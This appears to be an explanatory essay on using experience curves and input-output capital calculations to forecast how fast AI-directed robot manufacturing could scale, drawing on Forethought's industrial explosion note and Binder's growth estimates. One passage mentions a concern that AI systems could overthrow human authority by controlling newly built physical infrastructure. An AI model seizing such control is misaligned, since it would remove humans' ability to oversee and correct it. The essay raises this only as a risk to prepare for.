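# Can experience curves forecast how fast AI-directed manufacturing could scale up?

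## What an experience curve is and what it is being asked to predict

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to cumulative output, the number of units manufacturers have already made. The rule is that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Engineers and economists also call it Wright's law, the learning curve or the progress function. Military planners used it for aircraft, and energy analysts now use it to project the cost of solar power. More recently, some researchers who study advanced AI have applied it to robots to estimate how fast production would grow if AI systems ran the factories and the factories built more robots to work in them.

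### Wright's airplanes

Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published the finding in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). He had begun the work in 1922, according to Colasuonno's survey *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). Wright plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. Cost fell steeply and then levelled off on ordinary axes, but the points lay close to a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes.

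Wright's original claim covered only a given model of airplane made at a given plant, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) note in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, and he assumed that the manufacturer made no major changes during construction. He also had little data. In *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber, Mishina points out that one of Wright's two cases covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. Yet Wright's total-cost curve changed slope at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so its far end seems always to have been a projection.

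Better data came later from Boeing's Plant No. 2, which averaged 142,837 direct labour hours on each of the first five production B-17s it delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 on each airframe in August 1944. Mishina fitted the standard curve to 40 months of this record and estimated that labour hours fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, although he disputes that cumulative output was the cause.

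It is less clear why cost should follow this shape. Wright's successors kept the straight line because it was easy to compute with and fitted well. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) tries to derive the shape by treating experience as the set of situations in which the learner already knows what to do. Performance improves exponentially with practice if a job consists of similar situations, but follows a power law like Wright's if the job has a long tail of rare ones, because common problems come up early and each remaining problem takes longer to appear.

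In 1968 Bruce Henderson, founder of the consulting firm BCG, extended the rule to every cost of getting a product to its user, including research, advertising and overhead. He used "learning curve" for labour and production inputs only, and "experience curve" for the total. He put the decline at 20–30% per doubling and held that it continued "without limit", but only if managers kept pushing costs down. Most modern forecasts are closer to Henderson's version than to Wright's, because they follow the price of a whole class of product across an industry.

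### The formula and its conversions

In symbols the rule is

cost = B·x^(−w)

where x is cumulative output, B is the cost of the first unit and w is the learning exponent. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), whatever x was to begin with. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−w). A third way to state the same quantity is n, the number of doublings of cumulative output that it takes to halve the cost, and n = 1/w.

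| Doublings per halving (n) | Learning exponent (w) | Learning rate | Growth in cumulative output that halves the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 5 | 0.20 | 13% | 32-fold |
| 10 | 0.10 | 7% | 1,024-fold |

The last column shows that the expansion needed to halve a product's cost depends heavily on n. At a learning rate of 13%, the cost halves after a 32-fold expansion, while at 7% it takes a thousandfold expansion.

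Notation varies between fields. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, write the exponent as a negative number b and the learning rate as 1 − 2^b. Older engineering texts give the share of cost that remains after each doubling of cumulative output, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%. The cost being measured also varies. Wright tracked the average labour cost of all airplanes built so far, whereas J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, tracked the labour in each successive unit. After the first few units the two versions have the same slope, so a forecaster who mixes them will still get the trend right. The cost level will be wrong, because in Wright's version the latest unit costs less than the average by a constant fraction, roughly w.

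Solar panels, for example, have a learning rate close to 20%, according to Clancy in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Suppose a panel costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 (the starting numbers are invented).

| Doublings | Cumulative output | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $80.00 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $64.00 |
| 3 | 8,000 | $51.20 |
| 4 | 16,000 | $40.96 |
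| 5 | 32,000 | $32.77 |

Five doublings remove about two thirds of the cost. The first $20 of savings took 1,000 more panels; the last $8 took 16,000.

The table doesn't show how long each doubling takes. If the industry makes a steady 1,000 panels a year, the five doublings take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, a total of 31. If cumulative output doubles every year, they take five years. Henderson also noted that the yearly fall in cost shrinks towards zero when production does not grow, and that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year when accumulated output grows by a constant percentage. How fast costs fall therefore depends on the growth of production, which the analyst has to find out separately.

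### Experience, scale and time

Cumulative output is one of several things that might lower costs. Langlois (1999), in *Scale, Scope and the Reuse of Knowledge*, contrasts it with textbook economies of scale, in which unit cost depends on the rate of output. A plant that makes 100,000 units a year can justify machines that a plant making 1,000 cannot, even if both plants are new. Learning by doing is the gain from having made the product before.

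Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, set out the alternatives side by side. Goddard's rule makes cost a function of annual output q, as cost = B·q^(−s), and attributes progress purely to economies of scale. The generalised Moore's law makes cost a function of the date, as cost = B·e^(−mt), so that it falls by a fixed percentage each year whatever the volume made. (The original Moore's law concerned computer chips; the general form applies to any product.)

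Wright's account combined the effects of experience and scale. He wrote that workers became more proficient, but also that set-up time was spread over more units and that better tooling allowed factories to use less skilled labour. Mishina observes that this list matches, almost point for point, Adam Smith's reasons for the productivity of a pin factory, which Smith attributed to the division of labour and so to scale. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds that only one of Wright's three explanations is unambiguously learning, and argues that direct evidence has never adequately supported the later reading of the curve as a law of organisational learning.

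The effects of experience and scale are often hard to separate statistically, because cumulative and annual output usually rise together. Cases where production falls are more informative. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but labour hours per vehicle kept falling, which Lafond and colleagues take as evidence for experience over scale. The B-17 showed the opposite pattern. As Boeing cut production, hours per airframe rose from 15,316 in August 1944 to 21,357 in December. Lafond and colleagues, with data on many more wartime products, report that the B-17 result does not generalise. Across 62 technologies, Nagy and colleagues found Goddard's rule somewhat worse than the others at short-range forecasting. They concluded that learning has some effect beyond that of scale, and that scale probably matters a good deal.

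For most products, the choice of rule makes little practical difference, because Wright's and Moore's laws fit the data about equally well when output grows steadily. The choice matters when growth suddenly speeds up. In the solar panel example, if cumulative output had been doubling every year and manufacturers then fitted the next five doublings into a single year, Wright's law would predict a 67% fall in cost that year, and Moore's law 20%. Goddard's rule would predict a fall at least as large as Wright's, but cost would rise again if annual output fell. An AI-directed robot boom would be this kind of speed-up, and far larger than any in most of the historical data.

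### AI-directed manufacturing

AI-directed manufacturing is production that AI systems plan and control, first with human workers and later with robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough research note, describes it most fully. In the first stage, people do the physical work. They might wear phones or other sensors that let an AI system monitor the job and advise each worker in real time, while other systems redesign the process and coordinate large projects. This stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and supervision.

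In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. Forethought envisions a set of factories whose machines make parts for other machines and which together can reproduce the whole set, rather than a single robot that copies itself. Because the factories then produce their own labour force, growth can drive further growth. Forethought calls the resulting acceleration an industrial explosion and measures its pace by the robot doubling time, which is the time it takes for the number of robots and other machines that do physical work to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

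Forecasters care about the doubling time of production partly for military reasons. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the output of its rival. If production doubles every six years, the same head start gives it only about 26% more output. Binder also expects automated production to weaken citizens' influence over governments, which would no longer depend on them as taxpayers and soldiers.

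The speed of scale-up also matters because chips, data centres and power stations are physical goods, and Forethought expects a rapid expansion in their supply to speed up AI development in turn. It is also concerned about loss of control, because many of the ways AI systems might overthrow human authority involve controlling newly built physical infrastructure. Faster construction would leave less time to prepare for that danger.

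### From cost to volume

An experience curve gives a cost only once the analyst supplies a volume. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) states that its global Wright's-law forecast is conditional on cumulative deployment worldwide, while its Moore's-law forecast requires only the date. An energy analyst can take the deployment figure from a policy target or a market projection, but in a robot forecast the volume is the unknown.

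Forecasts usually take the quantity and timing of production from a source other than the experience curve, as Todd does in *How quickly could robots scale up?* Todd uses the curve only to estimate cost. Todd starts with humanoid robots at about $100,000 each and perhaps 10,000 made a year, assumes a 20% learning rate, and finds that a thousandfold increase in production, or ten doublings, would bring the cost down to about $10,000. (Todd counts doublings of annual production, which match doublings of cumulative output only while growth is steady.) Todd bases the estimate of how many robots the world could build on the car industry, which makes some 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year. If half of that capacity went to robots weighing 80 kilograms each, it would yield close to a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.

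To predict output from the curve itself, a forecaster has to add a rule for how lower costs raise output. For ordinary goods the link is demand, because cheaper products sell more. Lafond and colleagues warn that this link also makes the evidence for the curve harder to interpret, since a correlation between high output and low cost may partly reflect customers responding to the price. For robots that build robots, Forethought assumes a link through supply. If robots become twice as easy to make, the existing stock can make them twice as fast, and the growth rate doubles.

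The forecast then needs a starting doubling time, a learning rate for a product that hardly anyone has mass-produced, and a point at which the improvement stops. Wright's law doesn't provide any of these, and an error in any one could make the forecast wrong even if the law holds perfectly for robots.

Researchers have estimated the speed of scale-up in three ways. Forethought estimates an initial robot doubling time and then shortens it along an experience curve as cumulative output grows. Binder holds technology fixed instead of using a learning curve. He uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, which the companion series *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines as the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how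 quickly factories expanded in past emergencies and which robot components would run short. It assumes that ordinary human managers and engineers are in charge.

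## The case for extrapolating the curve to robots

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar base their forecast on a loop in which robots build more robots and the experience makes each new one cheaper. Growth would then be faster than exponential, because the growth rate would rise with the number of robots.

Factories have used machines to make machines since the Industrial Revolution without growing like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who make a similar case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain that machines have always needed people to work with them, so a shortage of workers eventually limits what extra machines can produce. That limit would disappear if AI systems and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour.

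### Three stages

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Mental work is easier to automate than physical work, partly because far more training data is available for it, including documents and screen recordings. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building the first million copies of a perfect robot would take years.

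In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Forethought multiplies three gains to estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Advice from AI could bring ordinary workers close to the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times their firm's average. Better planning could bring ordinary firms up to the level of top firms, which are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down. The gains may overlap, since top firms are probably more productive partly because they have better workers. On the other hand, a reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the estimate assumes a normal distribution of ability. The gain would be much larger if the best workers are many times better than the average.

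This gain, whatever its size, comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The loop starts in the second stage, when robots and other machines can do every physical task needed to make more of themselves. Many early robots might be humanoid, since most existing equipment suits human bodies. They might also spend most of their time making more robots, because that would be their most valuable work.

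The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines assemble a wide range of structures. Forethought expects engineers to keep shrinking their machines because small things replicate faster. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than large animals. A smaller object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in more material per unit of mass. In the LessWrong discussion, however, one author granted some chance that AI would skip factory robots and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

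### How fast the robots would double

Forethought estimates that a fully automated system with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour would initially take "on the order of a year" to double. It bases this on the value that factories produce per dollar of equipment and the time a robot would need to earn back its own cost. However, an appendix to the same note concludes with "a few years". For comparison, the note cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years.

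If technology then stood still, the growth rate would stay constant. Forethought expects the growth rate to double each time the cost of a robot halves, so n (doublings per halving) is also the number of times robots must double before their growth rate doubles. Forethought has no trustworthy cost data for robots, so it uses estimates from other industries and judges that n is probably between 1 and 5, which means a learning rate between 50% and 13%. Its middle case is n = 3, the figure it uses for the whole economy, which means a learning rate of 21%.

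### The carrying-capacity calculation

A sceptic might say that the Earth would fill up with robots before the technology had improved enough for very short doubling times. Forethought answers with a rough calculation:

1. The doubling time starts at one year.
2. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 2 × 10^17 watts, and 5% of that is 10^16 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts. If robots were equally efficient, 5% of sunlight could run 10^14 of them, more than 10,000 for every person alive.
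3. By May 2025 manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 (10^5) humanoid robots, most of them for companionship or social interaction. Growth from 10^5 to 10^14 is a billionfold increase, which is nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or about 30 doublings.
4. The ratio n applies to factors of ten as well as to factors of two. If it takes three doublings of robots to halve the doubling time, it takes three orders of magnitude to cut it tenfold.

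| Doublings per halving (n) | Reduction in doubling time over nine orders of magnitude | Doubling time at 10^14 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63-fold | 6 days |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 9 hours |
| 1 | 1,000,000,000-fold | 0.03 seconds |

Forethought rounds these results to "a few days", "a few hours" and "less than a second". Nobody could assemble 10^14 robots in less than a second, and Forethought doesn't use that figure as its forecast. It uses the calculation to argue that the curve would not reach a limit before doubling times fell to days or weeks.

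Energy sets the ceiling in this calculation. Forethought doubts that raw materials would set a lower one, because the human body shows that a humanoid machine can be made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. With current technology, materials look like more of a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that multiplying world energy use by 100 with solar panels would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times all known reserves and estimated resources. But they argue that the Earth's crust holds thousands of times as much at lower concentrations, and that better panels might need less. That is a reasonable answer about the ceiling, but it doesn't address how long the new mining methods would take to develop.

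Forethought's main caveat is that the calculation counts only robots. Robots also need factories, power stations and other machines. If one of these has a less favourable experience curve, and no substitute has a better one, it could hold back everything else.

The caveat matters even if every kind of capital has the same curve, because other capital has less room to grow. The number of humanoid robots can grow by nine orders of magnitude because hardly any exist. The rest of the industrial system is already large, and Forethought notes elsewhere that world energy use can grow by only three or four orders of magnitude. If the stock of machines grows in step with energy use and n is 3, this growth would cut a one-year doubling time to between two and five weeks, instead of nine hours. If n is 5, the doubling time would fall only to two or three months. These slower figures seem a better guide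 to the industrial system as a whole, since the one-year starting point describes industrial capital in general at least as much as it describes humanoids.

Readers of the LessWrong version suggested kinds of capital that might lag. One cited a meta-analysis in which solar panels took one to four years to generate the energy needed to make them. Panels of that kind would limit how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. Another reader replied that physics doesn't require it to take that long, and that some living plants double in days on sunlight alone.

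A third example was mines, which take more than a decade from exploration to a feasible project and several more years to plan and build. One author replied that a three-year construction time does not limit growth to one doubling every three years, because builders can start several mines at once. If robots double every year, the number of mines must grow eightfold every three years, which is workable. If robots doubled every month, the number of mines would have to grow about 70 billion-fold in the same period, so construction times would have to shrink roughly in line with costs for the acceleration to continue.

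### The comparison with flies and rats

Forethought also uses biology to estimate how fast complex machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build an industrial economy, so Forethought turns to animals with brains. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of about a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. From these examples, Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots.

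The note called this an upper bound. A LessWrong reader objected that there was no reason for evolution to produce the fastest possible design, and that a superintelligent AI could probably do better. One author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but would not call the figure a lower bound either, because flies may be unable to do what an industrial economy needs. Flies can't follow arbitrary instructions, and fast copying is of little use unless the copies can make everything else.

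Another difference is that flies and rats eat organic compounds that other organisms have already assembled, whereas factories start from ore. One reader estimated that growing an animal takes around 1 megajoule per kilogram and making industrial machinery takes around 100. The author pointed to duckweed, a floating plant that makes its own food and still doubles in a few days. The reader replied that plants take their ingredients from air and water and need to purify them very little, while industry has to separate metals from rock. These are rough estimates from a comment thread, but the objection seems right. Fast-breeding animals are evidence that complex bodies can grow quickly from prepared ingredients, but they are weaker evidence about a system that has to mine and refine its own.

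### From doubling times to dates

Forethought gives a doubling time for the start of the expansion and another for the end, but no dates. The dates follow from its assumptions. Let N be the number of robots, N₀ the number at the start and T the starting doubling time. If few robots wear out, N is close to cumulative output, and under Wright's law the cost of a robot is proportional to N^(−w), so the growth rate rises as N^w:

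dN/dt = (ln 2 / T) · N · (N/N₀)^w

With w = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. With any w above zero, the solution is

N(t) = N₀ · (1 − t/t*)^(−n), where t* = nT / ln 2

and N becomes infinite at time t*.

A simpler version shows why the date is finite. Suppose n is 3, T is one year, and the growth rate doubles only after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. In the formula, costs fall continuously instead of in steps, which brings the limit forward to 4.3 years.

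The formula also implies that the doubling time falls in a straight line, from T at the start to zero at t*. For n = 3 it gets about 12 weeks shorter every year:

| Years since start (n = 3, T = 1 year) | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Robots, as a multiple of the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1 |
| 1 | 9.2 months | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6.5 months | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 months | 35 |
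| 4 | 0.9 months | 2,300 |
| 4.32 | 9 hours | 1,000,000,000 |

At a constant doubling time of one year, a billionfold increase would take 30 years. Here it takes just over four, and almost all of it comes in the last four months. After two years, the number of robots would have grown only 6.4-fold if n is 3 and 5.1-fold if n is 5, compared with fourfold under plain exponential growth. It would be hard to distinguish these paths using two years of production figures, especially if the starting doubling time were uncertain.

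An infinite number of robots is impossible, so at least one assumption must fail by t*. The robots would reach Forethought's energy ceiling shortly before t*, only about six weeks earlier even for n = 5. Raising or lowering the ceiling tenfold would shift that date by less than a month, though it would noticeably change the top speed.

The date depends much more on n and T, and is proportional to both. With a starting doubling time of one year, growth diverges after 1.4 years if n is 1, 4.3 years if n is 3 and 7.2 years if n is 5. A learning rate of 50% (n = 1) instead of 13% (n = 5) therefore brings the date forward by almost six years.

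Changes in T matter just as much. A starting value of three years would fit the note's remark about "a few years". One of the authors pointed out on LessWrong that the analysis assumes the economy reinvests all its output, and that doublings would take five times as long at today's reinvestment rate of about 20%. That gives a starting value of five years.

| Doublings per halving (n) | Years to divergence, T = 1 year | T = 3 years | T = 5 years |
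|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 36.1 |

These times range from just over a year to 36 years, even though every case in the table uses the same law and a value of n within Forethought's range.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's version

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an experience curve more cautiously. They base it on solar power, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, or about 20% for each doubling of installed capacity. They assume that manufacturers have made 100,000 humanoid robots so far and that this total grows 100,000-fold, which is 16.6 doublings. At the solar learning rate, a robot would then cost 97.5% less. They estimate that factories would by then be making a billion robots a year, roughly ten times the number of cars made now, although a car weighs about ten times as much as a robot.

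They do not calculate how much the lower cost would raise the growth rate. Under Forethought's rule, a 97.5% fall would shorten a one-year doubling time to nine days. Their own argument for acceleration is qualitative. An industrial base that doubles in size has twice as many factories and can also make more chips to run more AI. If the extra AI improves efficiency at all, output more than doubles. The formula above supports this reasoning, since any positive learning exponent eventually leads to divergence, but the date can't be estimated without a value for the exponent.

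Their starting pace is somewhat slower than Forethought's. In one example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them build more factories, so the number of factories doubles about every 2.5 years. They also think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, citing fruit flies and duckweed, but say they are unsure how fast growth would be at its peak.

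### What Forethought has said since

Forethought has not changed the figures in the 2025 note, but has returned to the subject several times. In August 2025, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considered whether the country leading in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. One of its two arguments is that growth may keep accelerating after AI can do all human mental work, which would widen an early lead.

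Davidson and MacAskill discussed the industrial explosion in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast *ForeCast*. They covered the case for weekly doubling times, the limits that natural resources might impose, and why self-improvement might be a stronger prospect in physical industry than in software. They also renamed the later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". A doubling time of a week is close to the original note's cautious result of a few days, but much longer than its middle result of a few hours.

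In July 2026, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* featured Binder, who uses the productivity of existing industries to estimate roughly annual doubling. That is close to Forethought's starting speed, and the two disagree more about how much growth would accelerate from there.

### What the forecast assumes

The extrapolation depends on several assumptions besides the starting doubling time:

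- The curve has to hold far beyond past experience. Solar capacity has grown through about 17 doublings since 1976, while the carrying-capacity calculation covers 30, so even a small error in the learning rate would have a large effect by the end.
- Cumulative output has to be what lowers costs. If costs fell by 20% a year whatever the volume, robots would be only 62% cheaper after 4.3 years, and a one-year doubling time would have fallen to between four and five months.
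- Robots have to learn at a rate within Forethought's range, which it drew from other products.
- The improvement has to continue without reaching a floor. If a robot could never cost less than a tenth of today's price, the doubling time would stop falling at about five weeks. AI direction might change the curve as well, for instance if more capable systems learned more from each unit.
- A robot that costs half as much has to double the growth rate. If each halving of cost raised the growth rate by only 41%, the effect would be the same as doubling n, and the middle case would reach its limit after 8.7 years instead of 4.3.

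## The case for calculating growth from capital instead of learning

Most of these assumptions concern learning. A forecaster can set those aside by asking only how fast today's machines and factories could make more of themselves if they no longer needed people to run them. The answer depends on how much capital the economy has, how much that capital produces each year and how quickly it wears out. Government statisticians already measure all three. Forethought used a simple form of this method to estimate its starting doubling time, and Binder has since applied the method to the whole American economy, industry by industry.

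### Forethought's two quick estimates

Forethought starts by comparing the value of US manufacturing's physical capital with the sector's annual value added, which is the value of its output minus the materials and services it buys from other industries. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that goes into new capital, its capital stock doubles in a year. For 2022, Forethought puts value added at $2.6 billion and capital at $5.4 billion, which gives a doubling time of about two years.

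Both figures should be in trillions. Manufacturing value added was $2,684.5 billion that year, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). Capital of $5.4 trillion is also plausible, since the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts all private nonresidential capital at $33.7 trillion. The unit error doesn't affect the ratio. Forethought's summary table also inverts the formula by dividing by capital, but the worked example is correct.

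On these figures, a doubling time of two years is a little too long, because new capital would start producing before then. With continuous reinvestment, manufacturing capital would grow at 50% a year and double in 1.4 years, or in 1.7 years if a tenth of it wore out annually.

Forethought then raises its estimate of the doubling time, because the ratio ignores the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and because complex factories often take more than a year to build. It also lowers the estimate, because automated factories could run day and night and highly capable AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate is roughly a year or less. The management gain is a guess, and without it the estimate would stay closer to two years.

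The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do three times as much work by running around the clock, and that its output would double again because AI would direct it as well as the most productive people work. Its labour would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

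Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short, mainly because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Owners might spread a factory's cost over ten years of production. If robots doubled every year, the industry would have to build a second set of factories within that year, so the factory cost in each robot would be ten times as high. If factory cost is a fifth of today's price, the doubling time at which a robot's earnings cover its full cost is 13 months. It reaches two years only if factory cost is the entire price.

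Building factories faster also costs more. New factories usually take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building them in weeks. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year or less because free AI labour might halve the cost of making a robot. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

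Forethought credits the value-added approach to Constantin Arnscheidt and Binder, and Binder's later series builds on work by Arnscheidt. So the agreement between Forethought and Binder on the starting speed is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were unconnected.

### What input-output tables record

The value-added ratio leaves out the capital that manufacturing's suppliers use. A machine factory needs electricity, for example, so the capital in the power station that supplies it has to double too. Input-output tables make it possible to count the capital in the whole supply chain.

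Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder describes it as asking every business what it buys and from whom, then adding up the answers by industry. The resulting tables might show how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how fast industry could mobilise again for war.

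The US Census Bureau still runs the survey every five years. The tables take so long to assemble that the latest full set covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

### From the tables to a growth rate

Growth can be calculated without a learning rate, as an economy with a single industry shows. Suppose $1 of capital yields $1.60 of output a year. Production uses up half of that, 80 cents, as materials and energy. Replacing the tenth of the capital that wears out each year takes another 10 cents. The remaining 70 cents can become new capital, so the economy grows at 70% a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in ln 2 / 0.70 = 0.99 years.

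When an economy has more than one industry, its growth rate depends on the mix. Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy, and nothing wears out. Each dollar of machine output requires 50 cents of capital and 20 cents of energy, and each dollar of energy output requires $3 of capital. The energy therefore adds 60 cents to the capital needed for each dollar of machines, bringing the total to $1.10, and the economy can grow at most 91% a year. Looking at machine makers alone would suggest growth of 160%, because they add 80 cents of value with 50 cents of capital. Energy makes up a sixth of output in this example but more than half of the capital.

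The general calculation looks for the mix of industries that can expand fastest together:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. A·x is the output that industries use up as inputs, D·x replaces worn-out capital, and g·B·x is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at rate g. Household consumption and exports do not appear because the calculation assumes the economy reinvests everything and does not trade. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, guarantees that one mix of industries can grow this way with every output positive. That mix's growth rate is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out the method.

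In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves the equation for 398 American industries. He adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants to the $27 trillion of private capital, since automated factories would need those too. The capital data are coarser than the rest, covering only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each detailed industry the capital intensity of its broader group. The result depends heavily on these figures, so it is less detailed than the 398 industries suggest.

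### What the calculation gives

If labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do now, the economy would double in 1.1 years. Binder then adds, one after another, the cost of replacing workers, more expensive mining and energy, construction delays and household consumption. The table gives the doubling time in years after each addition, calculated from his growth rates.

| How fully plants operate | Free labour | Plus robots and computing | Plus costlier mining and fuel | Plus delays | Plus consumption |
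|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but equipment would still need to cool and parts would still wear out. The third row corresponds to what the Census Bureau calls emergency production, the most that plants could make in a wartime mobilisation.

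**Robots and computing.** Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers and that a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130. The robot pays for itself in six weeks. Forethought's figure was five months, almost entirely because it used a higher robot price. The economy still takes most of a year to double because robots are a small part of what it has to build. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Even if robots and computing were free, growth at emergency utilisation would rise only from 79% to 85% a year.

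Higher costs matter more. In Binder's tables, if robots and chips both cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilisation falls from 79% to 46%, and the doubling time lengthens from 10 to 18 months. Growth is still fast, but the change is large, so the tables don't support Binder's claim in the article that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly.

Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up capital that could have been producing elsewhere, and this loss is greater when the economy is growing faster. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders install materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. The growth rates in the table are based on delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If structures took two years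 on average to become useful, growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 79% to about 48%, a doubling time of a little over 17 months. This is the basis for Binder's statement that the economy doubles in well under two years even with delays.

**Consumption.** Americans reinvest a fifth of their output today, but most of that only replaces worn-out capital, so the economy grows slowly even though its machines could reproduce quickly. In the last column of the table, the economy reinvests slightly more than half of its net output. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half. Halving reinvestment halves the growth rate, so his figure implies ten months at full reinvestment, which is close to his emergency figure before delays. With delays and depletion included, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

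Binder thinks reinvestment might well be higher than half, because countries and companies would be competing. If two countries started equal, with a potential growth rate of 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's production after two years.

The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using a coarser set of 45 industries. Doubling times ranged from about a year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable.

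### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's American economy doesn't have. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix, and primary metals make up 0.6%, compared with 6.7%. Its many shops, offices and houses can't be used to make machine tools.

Binder therefore models the transition separately, with 71 broad industries. An imaginary planner continually decides how much new capacity to build in each industry. The planner can't exceed the capacity already installed and, in the basic version, can't let consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses them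 to measure the size of the whole economy.

With plants operating as they do now and no construction delays, utilities double in 4.3 years, quadruple in 6.2 and reach eight times their original size in 7.7. Round-the-clock operation shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years. Half-year construction delays and a savings rate of 50% lengthen it to 4.3 years again, and the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Saving more than about 70% of output makes almost no difference, because the machinery and metals industries can't absorb the investment any faster. The number of robots grows from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

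The same model therefore produces both the yearly doubling and the several years before the first doubling. A forecast that starts when full automation becomes possible should allow several years for the first doubling.

Growth also speeds up during the transition, even though technology never improves. At current utilisation, the first three doublings of utilities take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. A forecaster who saw this pattern in production data might mistake the economy's shift towards heavy industry for an experience curve. The acceleration would stop once the shift was complete.

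### What freezing technology buys and costs

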